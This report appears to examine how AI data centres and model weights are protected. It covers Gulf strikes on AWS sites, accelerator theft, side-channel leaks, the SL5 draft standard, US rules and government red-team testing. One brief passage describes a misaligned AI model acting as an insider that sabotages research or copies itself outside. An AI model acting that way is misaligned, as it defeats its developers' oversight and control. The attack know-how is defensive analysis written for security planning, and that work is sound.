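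| November 2026 | A note threatening a shooting leads to a partial evacuation of a data centre in Georgia | Threat only; police found no danger |

AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate buildings, power and cooling. If one zone fails, the others take over. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other. Iranian strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once, which the design was not able to handle, and banks and delivery services lost access to their systems.

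In April a second AWS zone in Bahrain went down, taking the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates zones. Most customers had already moved, some of them using backups. A spare site therefore has to be far enough away to be outside the same war, and a developer should keep a copy of its training progress there.

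The guards and fences at these sites were meant to keep out intruders, and only a country's air defences can stop a military drone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates are considering underground data centres, which would be better protected from drones but would still need cooling and power from the surface.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain facility because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment. Whether or not the claim is true, a site's customers can make it a target. A developer that rents space should therefore ask who the site's other customers are, and an operator should review its design basis threat when it signs a military customer.

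The Arizona case is smaller and closer to what American sites can expect from individuals. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports that the accused burned himself while installing the device and called for help, and that the explosion and fire caused $150,000 in damage. The substation belonged to the local utility, Salt River Project, so the data centres' guards had no authority over it. The attack on OpenAI's offices, described in Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, and the threat in Fox 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center* also seem to be the work of individuals. None of the three cases has a reported link to a foreign state.

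### Gladstone's site visit

In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre containing AI clusters with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. They asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get the facility running again, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. They also write that simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

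They redact the component, the method and the location, which is responsible but leaves readers very little to check. The public evidence differs between parts of the claim.

- The long repair time is plausible. Large transformers take years to arrive, and more than six months after the Gulf strikes AWS was still replacing equipment. However, AWS was also working in a war zone.
- The low cost cannot be checked. The operator assumed that the attacker already had the necessary parts, and he may not have counted training or scouting.
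- The loss of the whole site depends on one man's quick answer. In 2013 attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California, but the utility rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and finished repairs in 27 days.
- The wider claim about the industry comes from one tour and later conversations with people responsible for security at other sites.

Harris and Harris recommend that developers hire people with special forces experience to examine new designs. People with that background also made the original estimate. The estimate may well be right, but someone else should confirm it. A government could give the unredacted account to engineers with security clearances, send them to several other sites and publish only how many of those sites had the same weakness.

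Operators need not wait for that before buying the cheap additions. Suppose a long outage would cost $500 million and the additions cost $1 million a year. They are then worth buying if they cut the yearly chance of such an outage by at least 0.2 percentage points.

### Keeping track of accelerators

Data centre operators need to know at all times which accelerators they have. Software can check every chip's identity each day, but this does not prove which building the chip is in. Staff can count the machines in the racks, but a case may be empty. Using both checks, with different people carrying out each, makes it much harder to hide a theft.

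Repairs are the weak point in guarding accelerators. At a hypothetical site with 100,000 accelerators, of which 5% fail each year, about 14 leave the racks every day. A technician who labels one good accelerator a week as faulty and steals it would take 52 a year, about 1% of those removed as faulty. At $40,000 each, they would be worth about $2 million. The operator can catch the technician by comparing the serial numbers of accelerators that leave the building with those that reach the repair centre.

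Accelerators are also at risk in transit. The buyer and the carrier should both be present to count them at every handover, and the buyer should share routes and delivery times with as few people as possible. The police can escort the most valuable loads, and manufacturers can refuse to repair or update any chip whose serial number is on a shared list of stolen chips.

Someone who wants a model's weights rather than the chip may attack the chip inside the data centre. If the memory is encrypted, an intruder who taps the connection to it or removes it gets only scrambled data. But the accelerator must decrypt the weights to use them, so the chip and its keys also need protection. In October 2025 academics at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment.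 An attacker could then use the keys to help fake the proof that an Nvidia accelerator was running in its protected mode.

Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist, and their SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around the processor and its memory. A tamper-resistant enclosure typically has sensors that detect someone opening or drilling into it and erase the keys. The keys are gone within seconds, even if the police need 15 minutes to arrive. The enclosure does not protect against sabotage, and it may even help a saboteur, who can stop the machine just by setting off the sensors. Technicians also need a way to open the enclosure for repairs, and a dishonest technician could misuse it.

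The ten projects that experts in Gekker and colleagues' study considered most important include confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a program is using it, and a tamper-proof module for holding model weights. The module would be a good use of public research money, because manufacturers design mainly for customers who trust the security of their own buildings.

When an operator disposes of hardware, most of the risk of leaking data comes from storage drives and from small chips that keep settings and keys without power. An accelerator's main memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If the operator has encrypted a drive, destroying the key makes the data unreadable, though a careful operator will shred the drive too. Shredding old accelerators wastes money if they still have resale value, but selling them without checking the buyer may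 supply a state that cannot buy new ones legally.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check can show whether an accelerator is roughly where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. However, if he extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place, so location checks depend on tamper resistance.

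The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

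The act leaves the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March allows either inspections or location signals, and gives Commerce up to a year after the act becomes law to impose a requirement. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so an operator could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. This is a fair criticism, which Commerce could answer by choosing unannounced visits. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

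The industry's main objection has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. On 30 November, though, the company announced that certain cloud providers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations.

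The act is about smuggling, so it would do little to protect model weights at a data centre in Virginia. It would not cover accelerators that never leave the United States, and a spy can still use a chip that is in the right building.

### Leaked signals and secure rooms

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and sound, and the power it draws changes slightly as it runs. A spy with the right receiver can sometimes use these signals to work out what the equipment is doing. Governments call the study of this problem and the defences against it TEMPEST. Harris and Harris saw a demonstration in which someone inferred the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone.

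Suppose that a leak gives a spy 1,000 bits a second. The spy would need about 500 years to collect a 2-terabyte model, but only about a quarter of a second to collect a 256-bit key that decrypts a stolen copy. Most experts have therefore worried about keys. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to collect the weights themselves under certain conditions. To collect a 2-terabyte model within a year, the leak would have to be about 500 times faster than in this example. Harris and Harris black out their reasons, so this claim is even harder to assess than the one about sabotage.

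Metal shielding around a room or rack blocks radio waves. Filters smooth the power supply, fibre-optic cables leak less than copper ones, and a guarded zone around the building keeps receivers at a distance. Builders should include most of this from the start, because every pipe and cable that crosses the shield is a possible gap. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such leaks, and adds that secret chip designs make this hard for outside researchers to check. Intelligence agencies know the most about what an attacker can collect, so a classified review of a building's plans is one of the most useful things a government can offer.

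Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) is the US standard for rooms in which people handle the most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues base the Red Zones in their SL5 draft on it. The main requirements are:

- walls, floor and ceiling that form a continuous barrier, without gaps around pipes or cables;
- no windows, unless safety rules require them, and enough soundproofing that people outside cannot understand loud speech;
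- radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices;
- entrances with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else;
- motion sensors and alarms, with a response within 5 minutes if secret material is out in the open, or 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers.

Staff cannot lock a running accelerator in a safe, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies to server halls. The hypothetical site with police 15 minutes away would therefore not meet the limit, and a remote data centre would need its own guards.

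The standard fits an office better than a data centre. It was designed to protect conversations and documents, and a large server hall needs far more power and cooling to pass through its walls. Thiergart and colleagues accept that it may need updating, with extra rules for AI sites. It also does little against explosives or drones, because it is meant to keep secrets in. Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site manager would approve the finished room, whereas a government official approves rooms for intelligence work. A security chief may be reluctant to refuse approval when the company loses money every day the building stays empty.

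### Terms for sites abroad

IAPS expects power shortages and slow permitting to push many AI data centres outside the West, where they will be more exposed to attack. The United States cannot directly regulate how these sites are guarded, but most of their operators want American accelerators, so it can attach security terms such as inspections, limits on who may enter, and prompt reports of missing chips to export licences. IAPS also suggests using authorisations that approve a foreign site in advance.

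This pressure is strongest before delivery, because the Commerce Department cannot easily recover an accelerator once it is in a foreign building. The department keeps some leverage afterwards, since the operator will still want spare parts and the next generation of chips.

| Requirement | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's rule on overseas data centres | In force since 19 November | Who uses the computing power |
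| Conditions on individual licences, such as those for G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia | Binding on the companies concerned; Commerce announced these two approvals in November 2025 | Security and reporting, but the detailed terms are not public |
| The January 2025 "AI diffusion" rule | The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it | Would have tied large exports to detailed security standards |
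| Nvidia's tracking software | A company requirement, announced on 30 November | Location of chips at certain foreign cloud providers |
| Chip Security Act | Not yet law | Location or inventory of exported chips |

The November rule mainly concerns Chinese customers. It requires a licence for certain shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator may also need a licence if it starts using chips it already has to supply computing power to such a company. The rule helps to keep computing power from Chinese developers, but it does not require anyone to improve the physical security of data centres.

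No public American rule in force appears to set a design basis threat for foreign AI sites or specify how quickly guards must respond. The terms for G42 and Humain may do so. Publishing at least an outline of those terms would let developers compare sites before renting space, without revealing camera locations to attackers.

Licence holders cannot arrange every protection themselves. G42 can hire guards, but only the UAE can defend its airspace, and American inspectors need the host government's permission to enter. The US government would have to settle both matters with that government before approving the chips. More simply, a developer could use foreign sites for less sensitive work and keep the weights of its most capable models at home.

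## Setting a standard, testing against it and building secure sites

An export licence can require a foreign operator to guard its AI chips properly, but an inspector can't check compliance unless "properly" is defined. Domestic contracts and laws have the same problem. Governments therefore need written requirements that inspectors can check. They then need teams to test sites by attacking them, because a site can meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to theft.

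### From a requirement to a second test

A security standard should set requirements that an assessor can check. Rather than just forbidding anyone to copy weights out of a server hall, it could require that a hardware device limit outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second and that no employee be able to raise the limit alone. An assessor can find the device, measure the traffic and ask an engineer to try to raise the limit.

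A red team then tries to get data out anyway. Suppose it finds that the device works but a separate maintenance network has no limit. The company names someone to fix this by a certain date and disconnects the maintenance network in the meantime. After the fix, the red team repeats the attack and tries a variation, in case the engineers blocked only the exact route it used. Whoever maintains the standard should also hear about the gap, so that the next edition covers every outbound connection.

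A failed attack is weaker evidence that a site is secure than it may seem. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, a site that faces four independent attempts a year has a 41% chance of stopping them all. Testers would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Officials should therefore ask what the red team tried and how hard it tried, as well as whether it got in.

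### Who wrote the SL5 draft, and the attacker it assumes

The SL5 draft of March 2026 is the most ambitious public attempt at such requirements for AI. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, started in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project within a non-profit, with members from AI developers, data centre operators, chip providers and national security. About 100 specialists worked on the technical side. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though this does not mean they endorse it. The draft is not lenient, even though developers have an interest in a standard they can meet cheaply.

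Thiergart and colleagues assume an OC5 attacker, the strongest on RAND's scale, with 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a site belonging to a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. At that point the developer's most valuable model may be one it uses internally and never sells. The draft therefore protects research code as well as weights. It also covers a model's inputs, which could poison it, and its outputs, which a rival could use to train a copy.

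The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This adds a deadline to Nevo's idea of optionality. Six months is too short to construct a shielded building or design a chip, so the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. Most of the other rules will come later, using the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data as a starting point.

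The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and states only what a company must add or change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends a similar approach. One advantage is that auditors already know the catalogue. But the foundation also points out that some controls need adapting for the networks that connect accelerators, so an auditor who knows only ordinary computer systems will need help.

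### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The proposed SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network. It can span several data centres and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines, if each location meets the same strict building rules.

The network stores the weights in Weight Enclaves, each a group of machines in a single building. Developers train and run the model there on code they have tested and signed beforehand, and nobody may write code interactively. Experiments, including those the AI model designs, run elsewhere on the network, on confined machines with few privileges. This lets researchers try out unreviewed code quickly without running it in an enclave.

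Data from outside waits in a separate staging area while software screens it for hidden attacks, and people review what the software flags.

The draft limits how much data can leave an enclave but doesn't set a figure. A limit of 1 megabit per second, for example, would carry about 31,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, enough for roughly 600 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second. If nine-tenths of what they write is intermediate reasoning that can stay inside, the same limit is enough for about 6,000 agents, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest savings of this kind. Raising the limit tenfold would be simpler, but it would let a thief copy a 2-terabyte model in under three weeks instead of six months.

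The draft makes it much harder to train one model across several sites. Developers that do this normally exchange data between sites constantly, but the draft does not allow enclaves to connect directly, so anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues mention swapping drives once a day as a possible workaround, but they call it speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

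### What the draft leaves open

Besides their doubts about private vetting, Thiergart and colleagues list two main uncertainties: whether encrypted long-distance lines can withstand the best state attackers, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data. The draft requires companies to screen their training data but states that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An assessor could therefore confirm that a company screens its data, but not that the screening works.

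The draft also treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. The draft has no measures specifically for this yet, although the limits on code and outbound data would help.

SL5 also creates a commercial problem that gets less attention. In 2025 Thiergart asked whether a company could keep running a model under SL5 or would have to close everything off. The draft would allow the company to run the model for its own staff, but nothing on the SL5 network could be open to the public. A developer that earns its money by selling access to its best model would therefore have a strong reason to keep that model off the network.

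### A standard in stages

Drawing on 21 experts, IAPS proposes a standard for AI data centres that would start with today's best practices and add levels, the highest of which would protect against sophisticated state attackers. In the United States, NIST's computer security division would write it with CAISI, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the NSA's AI Security Center and industry. Governments could then require a particular level in contracts and export licences, and companies could use the standard to show insurers and investors how secure they are.

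| | SL5 draft | IAPS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The most capable attacker | Current best practice |
| Author | A non-profit task force | NIST, with other agencies and industry |
| What it covers | The developer's network, staff, buildings, chips and data | Decisions made in planning, building and running a data centre |
| Soonest use | Planning buildings and chips now | Contracts and licences once the baseline exists |
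| Main danger | Too demanding for anyone to adopt | Operators stop at the first level |

A baseline would be more useful to an official who needs something to enforce soon. But IAPS warns that some protections have to be designed into a building from the start, and an operator that builds only to the first level may find the higher ones impossible later. The baseline should therefore include a few items from the stricter standard that cannot wait, such as enough space around a server hall for shielding.

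### What American agencies have issued

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" (quoted in ANSI, *White House Releases New AI Action Plan*, 2025). The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST were to lead the work.

A year later NIST published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It analyses threats to the computers, storage and networks in an AI data centre and recommends, among other things, that a person approve a new model before it is put into use. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. These omitted topics cover most of the areas where companies need a government's help. Mondaq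 also notes that NIST's voluntary publications have often become contract requirements, so this draft may too.

Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act could go much further. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI it acquires, including weights, source code and training methods. The framework must cover insider threats and supply chains, and its strictest tier must protect the most capable systems about as well as the government protects its own national security systems. The Pentagon must then make the rules binding on contractors, after weighing the benefits against how much the rules could slow AI development.

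The act sets no deadline for the framework. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the Pentagon's existing security certification for contractors began with the 2020 defence act and was not final until autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in about 2031. The Pentagon owed Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026, but neither the update nor the framework seems to be public.

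| Text | What it covers | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's data centre draft | Computers, storage and networks | Voluntary | Comments closed on 25 September |
| Section 1513 framework | Physical and cyber security of AI the Pentagon acquires | Binding on contractors once it is in procurement rules | Required by law; apparently unpublished |
| General Services Administration (GSA) clause | Government data in language models | Binding on the contractors it covers | In new solicitations since 19 October |
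| Incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | AI agents that break out of their limits during training or testing | Voluntary | Issued in October |
| Senate bill S. 5601 | Reports on vetting, access and the prevention of theft | Would bind the largest Pentagon suppliers | Proposed on 29 September; not law |

The GSA clause described in The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) protects what agencies type into a model but not the model's weights. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* shows that the October guidance is about misbehaving AI agents rather than spies. The same article reports that CAISI and the NSA's AI centre now have "Super Intelligence" in their names.

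S. 5601 addresses the problem more directly. Under the bill, big suppliers would recertify their security information every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The Pentagon would learn what companies do about security, but the bill would not require them to take any particular security measures.

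Section 1513 and S. 5601 both work through Pentagon contracts, which leaves two large gaps. A developer shut out of Pentagon work, as Anthropic is, has no contract that could include the rules. Section 1513 also covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires, so it may not apply to the SL5 draft's main concern, a more capable model that a contractor keeps for its own research.

### What a government red team adds

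Private red teams can already trick staff, get past guards and find flaws that nobody knew about, and AI is making such flaws easier to find. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers.

Intelligence agencies have a stock of secret software flaws and tools that private testing teams lack. An agency can also bring receivers that detect leaked signals, or imitate the way a particular foreign intelligence service recruits people. With the carrier's agreement, it could alter a shipment to see whether inspectors notice. Nevo wants government exercises to combine undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception, and to include attacks that start with an employee's login.

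Giving testers a login at the start helps make up for their smaller numbers and shorter time. Twenty testers working for a month put in 20 person-months, while 1,000 attackers working for three years put in 36,000. No exercise can match that effort, but organisers can assume that the attackers have already done part of the work, and give the testers an employee's account or the building plans. The exercise then shows whether the remaining defences hold.

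### Consent, secrecy and repair

A physical test needs more than the company's permission. In 2019 a sheriff in Iowa arrested two testers inside a courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the building belonged to the county, and prosecutors took months to drop the charges. At a data centre, the landlord, the other tenants and the electricity company may all have to agree. The local police commander and the head of the guards should also know the date, so that their officers don't mistake a tester for an intruder and shoot.

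A company also cannot consent to tests that intrude on its employees' private lives, so the agreement should put homes, relatives and personal accounts off limits. It should also forbid real threats. Employees who let a tester through should be trained rather than punished. Any role for the CIA needs particular care, since American law bars it from internal security work.

Voluntary access has a partial precedent. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, sometimes in classified settings. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements cover the models' capabilities and not how well they are guarded, but they show that companies will trust an agency with sensitive access.

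An attacker could use the testers' report on a successful break-in to repeat it, so the company and the agency should keep very few copies, all offline. The testers don't need to touch the real model weights, because taking a dummy file of the same size is enough to show that the weights could be stolen.

A harder conflict arises if a red team gets in through a flaw that only the NSA knows about. The company will want to fix it, while the agency may want to keep using it against foreign targets. They should settle this before the test, so that the company isn't left knowing it is vulnerable but unable to do anything about it. The agency could use only flaws it is willing to reveal, or promise at least to explain how to block the attack.

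Nevo would require critical findings to be fixed quickly. Nuclear plants offer a model. American regulators stage mock attacks on them at least every three years and expect operators to correct serious weaknesses promptly. An AI developer could add guards or move the weights the same day, while permanent repairs take months. A flaw in a chip may take years to fix, and until then the site should hold only less sensitive models.

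### Nevo's route to a secure site

Nevo thinks no existing site can both make full use of the most capable AI and defend it against the best state attackers. He proposes three steps to achieve both.

CAISI, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy would first carry out a feasibility study covering which existing buildings they could convert, what a new one would need, what legal powers it would require and who would run it. One of the two departments would then fund small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them from scratch. These would be places to test equipment, train staff and do sensitive work for government clients. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and companies would help to run them, much as contractors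 run the national laboratories.

The pilots are easy to justify. If a pilot costs $500 million and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a fault that would cost $3 billion to correct in the finished building, it avoids $600 million in correction costs on average. But running a model needs far fewer accelerators working together than training one does, so a pilot that only runs models would reveal little about whether encrypted links can keep up with a huge training run, or whether a shielded hall can get rid of the heat. It would be worth adding a pilot that trains a modest model before anyone commits tens of billions.

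Government ownership also gives officials another way to pressure a company. In a dispute like the one with Anthropic, they could lock the company out of the building that holds its weights. The contract should let a developer move its weights to another approved site after reasonable notice, whatever the dispute is about.

### Commercial sites, national laboratories and federal land

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
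|---|---|---|
| Upgrade a commercial site | The power, accelerators and staff are already there | Other tenants, and walls and cables that are hard to change |
| Use a national laboratory | Guards, cleared staff and isolated networks | Commercial AI ends up close to weapons research |
| Build privately on federal land | The government can write security terms into the lease | The land does not make the building secure |
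| Build a government-owned site | One design for the whole building | Tens of billions of dollars, years of work and dependence on the state |

Upgrading a commercial site is the quickest option and probably the right one up to SL3 or SL4. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a high level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Power shortages already limit where developers can build, so cheaper power could be worth more to them than a modest subsidy.

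Some AI work has already moved into the national laboratories. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects the location to deter some spies, because an attempt to steal commercial secrets there might be mistaken for an attack on the nuclear arsenal. That mistake could also turn a theft into an international crisis. Spies may instead target the laboratories' partners, which often have weaker security.

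The laboratories can help without housing a developer. Staff from Argonne, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore worked with NIST on *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft set of security controls for supercomputers. Of the machines governments run, supercomputers are the most similar to AI training clusters.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its federal sites for private AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The main aim was to build quickly, but the leases are a good place for security terms because tenants sign them before finishing their designs. Thiergart warns that leading engineers will not move to the desert, but the SL5 draft would let them work in a suitably built city office.

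Public funding so far is small compared with the cost of Nevo's plan. Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million, available through 2026, to work with industry on AI models for science. That is less than 1% of the cost of a $20 billion site, and it is for models and data, not secure buildings. The AI Action Plan calls for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states, but GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* explains that these are for the military and the intelligence agencies. Building them would give the government experience with something like SL5, and a developer might be able to reuse the design.

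### How standards and tests fail

Companies can comply on paper without applying the controls in practice. For years Pentagon contractors certified their own cyber security, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined did not consistently apply the required controls. The certification scheme that section 1513 builds on was partly a response to this. Thiergart and colleagues list the self-certification of secure buildings among their open questions. The best warning sign of paper compliance is a red team getting in through a control that an assessor marked as met. If this happens more than once or twice, the assessors need to be replaced or better trained.

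A standard can also stop research or drive it elsewhere. If code takes three weeks to get into a Weight Enclave, researchers will do as much as they can outside it, and managers will start granting exceptions. The amount of work done outside, the number of exceptions and the average wait for approval are all easy to measure. Hiring more reviewers is usually a better response to long waits than loosening the rule.

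Testing improves security only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a weapons programme that had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Officials said they had worked out a solution but that for some reason nobody had put it in place. A company can guard against this by tracking how long its oldest serious weakness has gone unfixed, and by letting only the red team mark a weakness as fixed, after it has retried the attack and failed.
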